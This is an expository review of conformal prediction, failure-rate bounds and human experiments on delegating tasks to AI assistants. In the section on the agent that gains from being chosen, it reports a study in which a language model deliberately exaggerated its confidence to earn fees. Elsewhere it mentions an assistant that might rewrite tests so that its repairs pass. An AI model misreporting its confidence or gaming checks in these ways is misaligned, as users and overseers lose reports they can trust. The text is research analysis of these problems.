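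A "blind" user, who knows only the system's overall quality, should adopt it if q ≥ 1/(3λ). This threshold is twice the one calculated from the average gap between known points, because a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Gans compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the span at a random point averages 6.8 metres.

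A user who can see σ²(x) before each task uses the system only where σ²(x) ≤ q, and always gains something from having the system. At the threshold where a user who cannot see σ²(x) gains nothing on average, the informed user gains about 0.34 under Gans's formula, roughly a third of the value of a system that never errs. Far above that threshold, seeing σ²(x) adds little, because the user would delegate nearly everything anyway.

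That gain is an upper limit for conformal methods, because Gans's informed user knows the exact uncertainty of the individual task, which no method can guarantee without assumptions about the data. A user with only a noisy signal of that uncertainty gains an amount between those of the blind and informed users. An interval can provide such a signal if its width varies with the task's difficulty, whereas if the width is the same for every task, the user has to judge from the forecast alone.

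### Delegating to an assistant with different aims

An assistant may also pursue something other than what the user wants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model a person who is uncertain about an agent's accuracy, its values and its reach (the options open to it). They first ask when it would be rational to delegate every possible decision, and few real assistants would meet the conditions. If the agent shares the person's values, full delegation requires total trust, meaning that if the person learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the person must expect that too. If their values may differ, the person must also agree with the agent about which of any two acts is better, once the person knows what the agent believes and wants.

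Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and must decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. They know the agent is underconfident, estimating 60% when rain is certain and 40% when it is impossible. At prices between 40 and 60 cents, the agent buys exactly when it will rain. At lower prices it always buys and at higher prices it always refuses, as the person would have done. They can safely delegate this decision, even though they would sometimes disagree with the agent's choice if they learned its estimate.

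Better information doesn't always outweigh different aims. In another example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing, but his own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, each with probability one half. Over the twelve possible cases, his choices earn Alice 1.92 on average, so she does better deciding for herself. Delegating can be the better choice when Bob has options that Alice lacks. If they have the same beliefs and values but he can open two good boxes that she can't, his average payoff per box is 1.9 and hers is 0.67, so she would gain by delegating even after paying him a fee of 1.

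A coverage guarantee can account for an assistant having different aims from the user without identifying those aims, as long as the recorded outcome is what the user cares about. If the log records how long users needed to make each report acceptable, a long correction counts the same whether the assistant lacked knowledge or was pursuing something else. If the log records only whether a repaired program passed its tests, an assistant that rewrote the tests would count as successful. An assistant that gains access to new accounts or tools can also do things that appear nowhere in the calibration set, so past cases may no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

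### Letting a rule route the tasks

If a person has no private knowledge and would follow a fixed rule, a computer can apply the rule instead. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a system that divides image classification between a model and several human experts. The system accepts the model's answer when the prediction set contains one label, and when the set contains several, it sends the case to the expert who has been most accurate at telling them apart. An expert with modest overall accuracy can therefore receive the cases they are good at. On skin images with nine simulated experts, the method beat all the trained routing systems it was compared with for two of the three models tested, while using far fewer expert labels.

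The error rate α also determines how cases are divided between the model and the experts. A larger α usually produces smaller sets, so the model handles more cases and makes more mistakes. A very small α puts most labels in every set, so nearly every case goes to the expert who is best overall. Bary and colleagues try different values of α on 700 labelled cases and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. This is a reasonable way to tune the system, but the chosen α no longer reflects how much risk anyone has agreed to accept. It also isn't the error rate on the cases the model keeps, because the cases with single-label sets are not a random sample.

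Routing can also mean choosing among several AI systems. Andrews and Chen use their certificates to choose a language model for a query, based on noisy estimates of each model's quality. Sometimes a model with a lower estimated payoff has the best guarantee because its estimate is more precise. A user who wants the highest expected payoff might still prefer the model with the higher estimate.

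## Tests on AI systems: whether bounds on their behaviour hold

A user might see "95%" in any of three figures that can accompany an AI assistant. The first is the assistant's own confidence on the task at hand, such as a 95% chance of repairing a program, but nothing ensures that repairs succeed that often. The second is a coverage guarantee, such as the one split conformal prediction provides, which applies to the set or interval for the next task. The third is a bound on the failure rate across a population of tasks. For example, a developer might promise, with 95% confidence, that the assistant fails on at most 5% of them.

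### What a clean test record proves

A failure-rate bound is easiest to derive when the assistant passes every test. Suppose a developer draws N independent tasks from the population that users will delegate, and the assistant succeeds at all of them. If its true failure rate is ε, the chance of such a record is (1 − ε)^N. The developer chooses a small probability β and rules out every failure rate that would make a clean record less likely than β. The largest rate that remains satisfies (1 − ε)^N = β, so the bound is

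ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), 59 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, and 299 give about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the bound well. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) includes this result in a method for testing robot controllers written by language models. A controller the researchers wrote themselves for comparison met every requirement in 30 simulated episodes, which by the formula is still compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%.

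If the assistant fails once in 59 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 7.8%. To bring the limit back to 5%, the developer needs 93 runs in total, with no second failure.

The 95% is the test's confidence level, which means that an assistant that fails more than 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. But if a developer tests 20 versions that each fail 6% of the time, there is about a 41% chance that at least one passes, and a developer who publishes only that result will advertise a false bound.

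The same clean record gives a different bound for the next task. If the tasks are exchangeable, the chance that N successes are followed by a failure is at most 1/(N + 1), because a single failure among N + 1 tasks is equally likely to come at any position. For 59 runs this is 1.7%. This probability is calculated before testing and allows for the assistant failing the test, so it is not the chance that an assistant that has already passed will fail the next task.

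Users can use a failure-rate bound to decide whether to delegate a whole class of work. In the earlier repair example, where a missed failure takes two hours to fix, a 5% failure rate means delegating takes 5 + 0.05 × 120 = 11 minutes on average, well below the 30 minutes for a repair by hand. But the bound is the same for every repair, so it can't help users choose which ones to do themselves.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

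An assistant's own confidence varies from task to task, which would make it more useful if it were accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested its accuracy on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks typically require changes to several files. They used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. One copy of each model attempted the repair and another estimated the chance of success.

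The estimates were far too high. After reading each finished repair, Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% of its repairs worked. GPT estimated 73% and succeeded on 35%, while Claude estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%.

Delegation decisions depend on the forecast made before work starts, when the estimating copy could read the code but not run or change it. At that stage, Gemini's average forecast was a 99% chance of success. In the repair example, delegating saves time when the chance of success is above 79%, so a user who relied on Gemini's forecasts would delegate almost every repair. At a 22% success rate, this would take about 99 minutes per repair, more than three times as long as working by hand.

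Forecasts that are too high can still separate likely successes from likely failures. Kaddour and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Forecasts made beforehand scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. Forecasts made afterwards scored 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51, although the estimating copy had by then seen the repair. With 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance, but all three models scored lower afterwards. A plausible-looking repair may have made the estimator more confident. For one failed repair to a web browser's code, the estimator forecast a 45% chance of success beforehand, citing a setting that would be hard to get right, and 82% after seeing the repair.

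Forecasts made during the work were no more dependable. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The estimates fell about as much on repairs that eventually succeeded as on those that failed, so a user who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would also have abandoned repairs that were going to succeed. Only Gemini's forecasts became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

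Asking several models is also a weak safeguard. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Telling the estimator to look for bugs before giving a figure reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 37 to 24 percentage points for Claude and from 42 to 30 for GPT, but it about doubled the cost per repair. For GPT, the instruction simply lowered all estimates by roughly the same amount. A correction fitted to past outcomes reduced GPT's gap much further, to 1 point.

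Such a correction changes the forecasts but not their order, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. Most corrected forecasts would be fairly close to GPT's 35% success rate. A user who needs a 79% chance of success would rightly stop delegating, but would get little help in finding the roughly one in three repairs that GPT could do.

### When the agent gains from being chosen

An agent may overstate its chance of success by mistake or because it has a reason to exaggerate. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. In each of two rounds, the agent learns whether its chance of success is high or low and reports either "high" or "low". The user then either delegates or does the task themselves, which costs more but always works. Some agents always report honestly and others maximise their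 fees. The user doesn't know which kind they face or how able it is, and sees how well the agent does only if they delegate.

Honest reporting by fee-seeking agents is never an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. A user who believed every report would blame bad luck for a failure that followed a confident report, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

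How much the agent exaggerates its confidence depends on what it would lose by failing. Let δ be the weight the agent places on the present fee, 1 − δ the weight on the next, and p its chance of success on a hard task. If one failure would lose it the next fee, exaggerating gains it δ, with an expected loss of (1 − δ)(1 − p). If the gain is larger than the expected loss, the agent reports high confidence on every hard task. If the gain is smaller, it still does so some of the time, because if it were always honest, the user would again be willing to forgive a failure. If the agent's reputation can survive a failure, it always exaggerates. The agent may also understate its chances on an easy task, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

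Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge could not explain any false report. They tested it in 100 situations, varying the user's beliefs and the weight given to the present fee. The model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones.

The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate on every hard task, it exaggerated on about 72% of them. Its stated expectations explain much of the difference. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee in cases where its reputation was safe. Given those expectations, its reports nearly always maximised its own predicted earnings.

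In a second test, the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. With the game's incentives, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence reports also became less informative, as the difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers shrank from 29 points to 14.

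Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the reports in the first test would lose 68% of the possible gain from delegating to an honest agent. Information missing from the reports accounts for 71% of that loss, and a user could not recover this part even by knowing exactly how the agent exaggerated. However, a formula stands in for the user, and the experimenters gave the model an explicit payoff. The study shows that a model can respond to such incentives, but not how often ordinary assistants face them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human approval might unintentionally create similar ones.

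### What calibrating on outcomes repairs

A bound calibrated on outcomes avoids the damage from both honest overconfidence and steady exaggeration, because it uses the agent's figures only to sort tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and the agent reports as the model did in the first test. About 64% of tasks with a confident report are then easy, since 0.983/(0.983 + 0.56) = 0.64. Bounds computed from a record of outcomes would reflect the lower success rate and so allow for the exaggeration, but they couldn't identify the hard tasks among the confident reports.

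The record used for calibration must come from reports made under the same incentives the agent will face in deployment. In the mathematics test, answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% were right 87% of the time when there was no game and 74% of the time when there was. A developer who calibrated on the reports made without the game and then deployed the agent for a fee would promise an accuracy 13 percentage points too high.

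Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply this approach to 16 agent systems that answer audit questions about hospital patients' records. Each agent finishes its audit and states a confidence. The organisation accepts audits above a threshold and sends the rest to a clinician, so the choice comes after the work is done. If c is the share of audits accepted, a the success rate among them and h the clinicians' success rate on the others, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

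R = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on 375 cases, then fix it and measure R on another 375. An arrangement qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on R reaches the target. Confidence figures therefore affect which audits a clinician sees, but the evidence for the bound comes from outcomes. The study assumed a 90% success rate for clinicians and did not measure it.

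Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review, depending on how well their confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 needed only 10.9% review to reach an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but failed to qualify because its lower bound was 3.7 percentage points below that.

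### Predicting behaviour from a model's internal state

A developer who can inspect a model while it runs can also get forecasts from probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal state to predict, before it writes a word, what it will do. Ashok and May (2025) train such probes in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, using a four-step procedure.

1. They run the model on many prompts and store its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each prompt. They also record what the model then does, such as answering or refusing. For Llama 3.1 8B, their main test model, they take the numbers from the 18th of its 32 layers.
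2. They fit a probe that converts these numbers into a probability for each behaviour. Fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough.
3. On separate prompts, they look for the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions are right, counting only prompts where its highest probability reaches the threshold.
4. For a new prompt, the system uses the probe's prediction if it reaches the threshold. Otherwise the probe abstains and the model runs as usual.

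| Behaviour to predict | How often the probe answers | Accuracy when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Declining an unanswerable question | Over 15% and 44% of prompts in two datasets | Over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% | Over 90% |
| Failing to follow a required JSON format | Over 8% in two datasets, never in a third | At least 84% |

Probes could also predict whether the model would be confident in its answer, but they gave a prediction for only about 4% of prompts. They did worse when the model's output was long, as it usually is for delegated work. They also failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Ashok and May attribute this failure to the model itself lacking the necessary information. Probes are therefore better at predicting which action an assistant will take than whether its work will be correct.

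Ashok and May describe the 90% as a conformal guarantee, but their procedure doesn't fully support that. Step 3 sets the threshold without correcting for the number of validation cases. More importantly, ordinary coverage counts abstentions as covered, so a probe that answers 15% of prompts could have 90% coverage and be right on only a third of its answers. High accuracy on the answered prompts is a good experimental result, but it can fall short of the target, as it did for JSON (84%).

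### Assessor models

Users of commercial assistants usually can't see the assistant's internal states, but they can compare a new task with past ones. An assessor is a separate model that predicts another system's score on a task before that system runs. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo explain in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) that developers train assessors on test results, often from many systems at once. An outside auditor can build an assessor without help from the assessed system's developer.

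Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built assessors for 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. They first had a language model rate each of 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, covering demands such as logical reasoning and specialised knowledge, as well as how unusual the question was. A further scale measured how hard the answer was to guess. They then trained a statistical classifier for each model to predict success from these ratings.

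On questions from familiar tasks, the assessors had an average AUROC of 0.84, and their probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on average. When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks from training, AUROC fell to 0.81 and the average error rose to 2 points. Withholding whole benchmarks reduced AUROC to 0.75 and raised the error to 4 points. A language model trained directly on the question text to act as an assessor did as well on familiar tasks, but on new benchmarks its AUROC fell to 0.69 and its average error was 12 points.

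These figures are much better than the 0.53 to 0.64 for agents forecasting their own repairs, but the two aren't directly comparable, because most benchmark questions have short answers and a repair takes many steps. The best reasoning models were among the hardest to predict on unfamiliar material. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues suspect their collection had too few questions hard enough to make o1 fail.

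An assessor can also supply the forecast of correction time for a conformal interval. In experiments on ordinary prediction models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that training an assessor directly on squared error was often not the best way to forecast it. It was often better to train the assessor on a measure that levels off for large errors, then convert its forecasts back to squared error. The same method might help when a log of correction times contains a few extreme values.

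### Scores from a model acting as judge

Calibration requires a record of outcomes. For drafting work, this means grading each draft, a job developers often give to another language model. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether conformal intervals around a judge model's ratings contain human ratings. They compared nine methods with a 90% coverage target, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split 30 times.

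For summaries of news articles, most methods came close to the target. With a version of DeepSeek-R1 as judge, Sheng and colleagues' preferred method covered about 90% of human ratings on all four qualities they examined. On the rating scale of 1 to 5, the average interval was 0.69 points wide for factual consistency and 2.30 points wide for coherence, which is more than half the scale.

On four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 examples each, the same method covered only 85% to 88% of the ratings. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples were responsible, and coverage did rise towards 90% as they used more of the calibration data. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, since a correctly separated calibration set gives at least 90% coverage on average at any size. The way the intervals were fitted probably violated the theorem's conditions. Many of the missed ratings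 lay just outside an interval, and moving the endpoints to the nearest possible ratings raised coverage to between 87% and 92%.

The experiment also shows why the log should contain human judgements. GPT-4o mini's fluency scores for summaries differed from the human average by nearly 2 points, while the midpoints of intervals calibrated on human ratings were off by about half a point. If a developer calibrates only on a judge model's scores, the guarantee covers the judge's next score, which people may disagree with.

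### When past cases stop matching new ones

All these methods assume that new cases resemble past ones, and coverage also varies with the calibration set. Kladny and colleagues warn about small calibration sets, but note that this warning doesn't generally apply to methods that control the error rate with high probability. The zero-failure bound is one of these methods, so a small test just gives a looser limit, such as the 9.5% from 30 runs without a failure.

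A change in the mix of tasks can invalidate either kind of promise. In the report example, coverage was 97.5% on easy reports and 60% on hard ones. If the share of hard reports rises from 20% to 50%, overall coverage falls from 90% to about 79%, even though the assistant and the intervals have not changed. Likewise, an assistant that never fails on easy tasks but fails on 20% of hard ones has a failure rate of 4% with the old mix and 10% with the new one. A 5% bound that was true when the developer issued it would no longer hold.

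If the developer knows the new mix, reweighting the calibration cases can restore coverage. Each past hard report would count 2.5 times and each easy one 0.625 times, so that the old record matches the new proportions. This works only if hard reports are still as difficult for the assistant as before.

A bound that holds for one model can fail for another. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated prediction sets for several language models on the same multiple-choice questions, aiming for 90% coverage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sets had to include every answer the model gave a probability of at least 1.3%. For Mistral 7B, the threshold was 0.0025%, about 500 times lower. Mistral gave the correct answer a probability below 0.1% on more than a fifth of questions, so using Llama's threshold would have reduced its coverage to less than 80%. Updating a single model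 may change the threshold less than this, but the old threshold has no guarantee for the new version.

Chatrath and colleagues treat a reliability result as valid only for the combination of agent, tools and task population that produced it. If any of these changes materially, the developer has to rerun the tests. If only the target or the assumed quality of human review changes, the developer can reuse the old outcomes and just redo the calculation.

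Hu and Su found that coverage can fail even when the model and the questions stay the same. They calibrated four models answering alone, then showed them messages from other models. Average coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the other models all gave the same wrong answer. It rose slightly above the target when they all gave the right answer or disagreed.

The messages changed how the models scored the possible answers. In Hu and Su's illustration, a prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.42. A model working alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading the messages, the model gives the correct answer 0.25 and a wrong one 0.70, so a user would see a short, confident-looking set containing only the wrong answer.

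The average also hid a larger drop in coverage on some questions. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, its overall coverage under pressure was 76%. But coverage fell from 87% to 47% on questions where the predictor's confidence in the correct answer had been only just high enough for inclusion.

Reweighting can't correct this, because the questions are identical and every weight equals 1. Setting a separate threshold for each model helped only partly. Gemma 2 9B kept its 90% coverage, but Mistral fell to 74%, Llama to 72% and Qwen2.5 7B to 61%. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, fell to 63%, although it had been the most confident when answering alone.

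Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, provided the developer knew about the pressure in advance. It did this by enlarging the sets from an average of 2.4 of the four possible answers to 3.1. A system that acts on its own only when the set contains a single answer would then act on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone.

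## Experiments with prediction sets

Even when a prediction set has the coverage its developer promised, a person may still have to choose among the answers in it. Several experiments measure how well people make that choice. Most participants were paid online workers rather than professionals such as physicians, and they labelled images or short texts with a prediction set shown beside each one. These experiments study advice rather than delegation, but they are relevant to delegation when they also report how well the model would have done alone.

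### Conformal sets against a fixed list of three

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether people benefit when the size of a set reflects the model's uncertainty. A list of the model's three most likely answers always has three entries, so it offers alternatives without showing how uncertain the model is. A conformal set gets larger as the model becomes less confident. The trial had 450 participants across three tasks. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw lists of three and 50 saw conformal sets.

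The researchers gave both kinds of set the same coverage, meaning they contained the right answer equally often. They first measured how often the lists of three missed the right answer on past cases. The lists missed it for 8.5% of online comments, so the researchers built the conformal sets for comments with the same error rate.

In the photograph task, participants had 0.22 seconds to look at a photo of a common object, taken from an awkward angle, and then chose one of 20 labels. In the other tasks, they chose one of ten sentiments for a Reddit comment or one of 20 categories for a name in a Wikipedia sentence. Everyone practised on 20 cases and earned a bonus for correct answers. They saw the correct answer after each response, in both practice and the test.

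On every task, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown lists of three. In the table, p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two displays were equally helpful, and d is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Labels per conformal set | Conformal sets against lists of three | Conformal sets against no help |
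|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.68 | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 |
| Comments | 2.49 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p = 0.000000005, d = 1.0 |
| Names | 1.82 | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 | p = 0.00000003, d = 1.0 |

For comments, a d of 0.4 corresponds to a difference of 3.7 percentage points (59.1% against 55.4%). Lists of three did better than no help on comments and names, but not clearly on photographs (p = 0.1). The researchers replaced one dataset and changed the statistical test after registering their plan, and their accuracy tests were one-sided. Doubling the p-values to make the tests two-sided would raise the largest one for conformal sets to only about 0.04, so the finding doesn't depend on using one-sided tests.

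Conformal sets did not reliably save time. People labelling names were faster with them than with lists of three or no help (d = 0.9 in both comparisons), but the differences in speed on the other tasks were not statistically significant. On comments, people without help were the fastest on average. Reading a set takes time, which can cancel out the time saved by having fewer labels to consider.

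The trial doesn't show why the conformal sets did better. They were shorter than the lists on average, and their length varied with the model's uncertainty; either difference could have helped. No group saw a single answer with a calibrated probability, so the trial also doesn't show whether a set is a better way to express the same model's uncertainty.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. People without help also did best on these cases, so largely the same cases were hard for people and for models. Someone deciding what to delegate would therefore get the clearest guidance on tasks they could do fairly easily themselves.

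### What an adoption rate measures

Participants could ignore the sets. With conformal sets, they picked an answer from the set in 95% of photograph trials, 92% of comment trials and 99% of name trials, compared with stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With lists of three, they picked an answer from the list in 97%, 94% and 99% of trials. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people may be better able to judge when to trust conformal sets because the sets vary in size.

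The close match between adoption and coverage is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because the two can match even when participants don't rely on the sets. A participant who ignored the sets but always knew the right answer would pick a label from the set exactly as often as the set contained that answer. Lists of three also contain more labels than the average conformal set, so a participant's own choice is more likely to be among them by chance.

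Feedback is another possible explanation. Someone who practised on 20 comments and then labelled 50 would have seen about six sets miss the right answer, and could have learned how often to overrule them. Adoption stayed close to coverage when the researchers switched to a weaker model for photographs, with coverage of roughly 80%, but this could happen whether people believed the stated rate, learned from feedback or knew some of the answers.

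Appropriate reliance depends on which sets people overrule. A person who overruled 8% of the comment sets at random would mostly reject sets that contained the right answer.

Choosing the right label from the set was a bigger problem. People given conformal sets for comments chose an answer from the set in 92% of trials but were right in only 59.1%, so they must have chosen a wrong label from the set in at least 33% of trials. Only about 8% of sets lacked the right label, so in at least a quarter of all trials, people chose a wrong label from a set that contained the right one.

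### When the model alone does better

The model's most likely answer was correct for 67.2% of comments, 8 percentage points higher than the accuracy of people with conformal sets. It was correct for 91.1% of names, also higher than the accuracy of people who had its help. Delegating every case would therefore have improved accuracy on both tasks. On photographs, it would have reduced accuracy, because people with conformal sets did better than the model's 83.3%.

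Part of the gap on comments may arise because Cresswell and colleagues deliberately hid the model's ranking of the labels and its confidence in each, so participants shown three sentiments couldn't tell which one the model rated most likely. Someone who always chose the model's top-ranked label would have outscored the average participant.

The photograph results also differ between kinds of object. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these than people without help. The model was better than people at recognising backpacks, books and candles, and the two together sometimes did better than either alone. A user who knew about these differences could delegate photographs of books and classify those of buckets themselves. However, the sets came with a single coverage rate for all 20 kinds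 of object, so users couldn't tell from it which kinds the model recognised poorly.

### Familiar and corrupted images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people a labelling task with 1,000 possible labels. Each participant labelled 16 images. Four resembled the images used to train and calibrate the model. The researchers had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost.

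One group of 150 saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set designed for 95% coverage. The top-answer and top-ten displays included the model's confidence scores, while the conformal set only listed its labels from most to least likely. All participants could also search the full list of labels.

The researchers chose equal numbers of images that were easy and hard for the model, and within each group, equal numbers with smaller and larger prediction sets. On hard familiar images with smaller sets, which averaged 8.0 labels, people shown the sets were right 74.2% of the time. People shown the model's top ten answers were right 64.5% of the time, and those shown only its top answer 55.6%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. On hard familiar images with larger sets, which averaged 51.5 labels, people shown the sets were right only 52.8%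 of the time.

The corrupted images produced both the worst and the best results for sets relative to the other displays.

| Corrupted images | Labels per set | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 5.0 (smaller), 28.1 (larger) | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

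For the easy corrupted images, the model's top answer was always right, so any other labels could only distract people. People shown prediction sets were about 10 percentage points less accurate than people shown only the top answer. The lack of confidence scores may also have contributed, since a high score would have been a reason to accept the first label.

On the hard corrupted images, the model's top answer was almost never right. Its top ten answers contained the right label for 60% of the images with smaller conformal sets and 20% of those with larger ones, while the conformal sets contained it for 90% of both. The smaller sets nearly doubled people's accuracy compared with no predictions. People did no better with the larger sets, which averaged 91 labels, than with no predictions, but the other displays made them 11 to 22 points less accurate on these images than they were without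 help.

The sets could do this only because their coverage stayed high. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to corrupted images, which are not exchangeable with the clean ones used for calibration. On the 40 corrupted images in the experiment, coverage happened to be 95%. Across all the test images with the same kinds of corruption, it ranged from 91% for one type of blur to 72% for another. Zhang and colleagues leave open how people would do with long sets that omit the correct label more often.

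Whether people with prediction sets do better than the model alone also depends on the kind of image. On familiar images, both were right 73% of the time, so human review didn't improve accuracy on average. On corrupted images, people with sets were right 63% of the time and the model 52%. Because the researchers chose half the images for being hard, these percentages are a poor guide to accuracy on an ordinary batch. But they do suggest that human review is most useful when the inputs differ from those the developer tested on.

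### What people thought the sets were worth

After the 16 images, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay, out of possible earnings of $8, to use the same display for another 16. Participants would pay an average of $1.78 for conformal sets, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.70 for the top answer, with widely overlapping ranges. These groups had earned about $0.98, $0.88 and $0.86 more, respectively, than people who saw no predictions. Participants therefore overvalued every display by roughly 80 to 96 cents, and they did not value the sets more than the other displays, even though the sets had raised earnings slightly more. The question was hypothetical, and no participant knew what they would have earned without help.

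In an earlier experiment by Varun Babbar, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller in 2022, people labelling images reported more trust in conformal sets than in single answers and found them more useful, according to Zhang and colleagues. The experiment had 15 people per group, too few to detect a plausible difference in accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues add that the experimenters selected images by hand, favouring some on which the model's top answer was wrong. The guarantee did not apply to images chosen this way, and the single answers looked worse than they would have in normal use.

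### Smaller sets

The drop from 74.2% to 52.8% on hard familiar images probably overstates the effect of set size. The larger and smaller sets belonged to different images, and an image that needs 50 labels to reach the required coverage is usually harder for people too.

Cresswell and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of set size. They repeated the comment task with the same model and target coverage but a less refined conformal method, which produced an average of 2.77 labels per set instead of 2.49. Accuracy was 56.9% with the larger sets and 59.1% with the original ones. This difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.8 points. At any given set size, people did about equally well in both versions. The less refined method differed mainly in producing fewer single-label sets, on which people were most accurate.

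Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) provide much stronger evidence in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 distorted photographs in 16 categories. For each photograph, they tested every set that a conformal method could produce from their classifier's ranking, from one label to all sixteen. When a set contained the right label, people chose correctly more often if the set was smaller, except on photographs so easy that size hardly mattered. Because the same photographs appeared with small and large sets, differences in difficulty explain much less of this result.

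Raising the coverage rate, for example from 90% to 99%, makes the right answer more likely to be in the prediction set but harder for the reader to find there.

### Requiring people to choose from the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested whether people should be allowed to choose labels outside the prediction set. In the strict version of their system, participants could choose only labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any label. In both versions, participants could choose any label if the set was empty.

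People were more accurate under the strict version at every error rate that gave competitive results, even though the lenient version lets them answer correctly when the set lacks the right label. The researchers explain this by counting answers in the lenient version. There were fewer cases in which participants found the right label outside the set than cases in which they answered wrongly although the set contained the right label. This is only a partial explanation, because some of those wrong answers were also in the set, so the strict version would not have prevented them.

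In the strict version, where people must choose a label from the set, accuracy is the coverage rate multiplied by how often they choose correctly when the set contains the right label, leaving aside empty sets. Participants working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. At 90% coverage, people would have to choose correctly from 84.4% of the sets that contain the right label to match their accuracy alone, and from 94.2% to match the classifier. Higher coverage raises the maximum possible accuracy but makes the sets larger, so accuracy is best at an intermediate coverage rate.

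To find the best coverage rate without testing each one separately, the researchers assume that a person who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set containing it. If a participant correctly chooses "oven" from a set of five labels, the system can infer a success for every smaller set that includes "oven" and a failure for every set that excludes it. If the participant misses "oven" although it is in the set, the system infers that they would also have missed it in larger sets. Each answer therefore gives information about at least half of the coverage rates still under consideration. Nobody can check the assumption directly, since it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set, but algorithms that used it learned the best rate faster on the recorded answers.

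The strict version also automates part of the work. When a set has one label, the participant has nothing left to decide, so the classifier has in effect done the task. Participants had no choice about this, since the design fixed their adoption rate at 100% whenever the set wasn't empty. Their answers show how accurate the arrangement is, but not whether they would have accepted it voluntarily.

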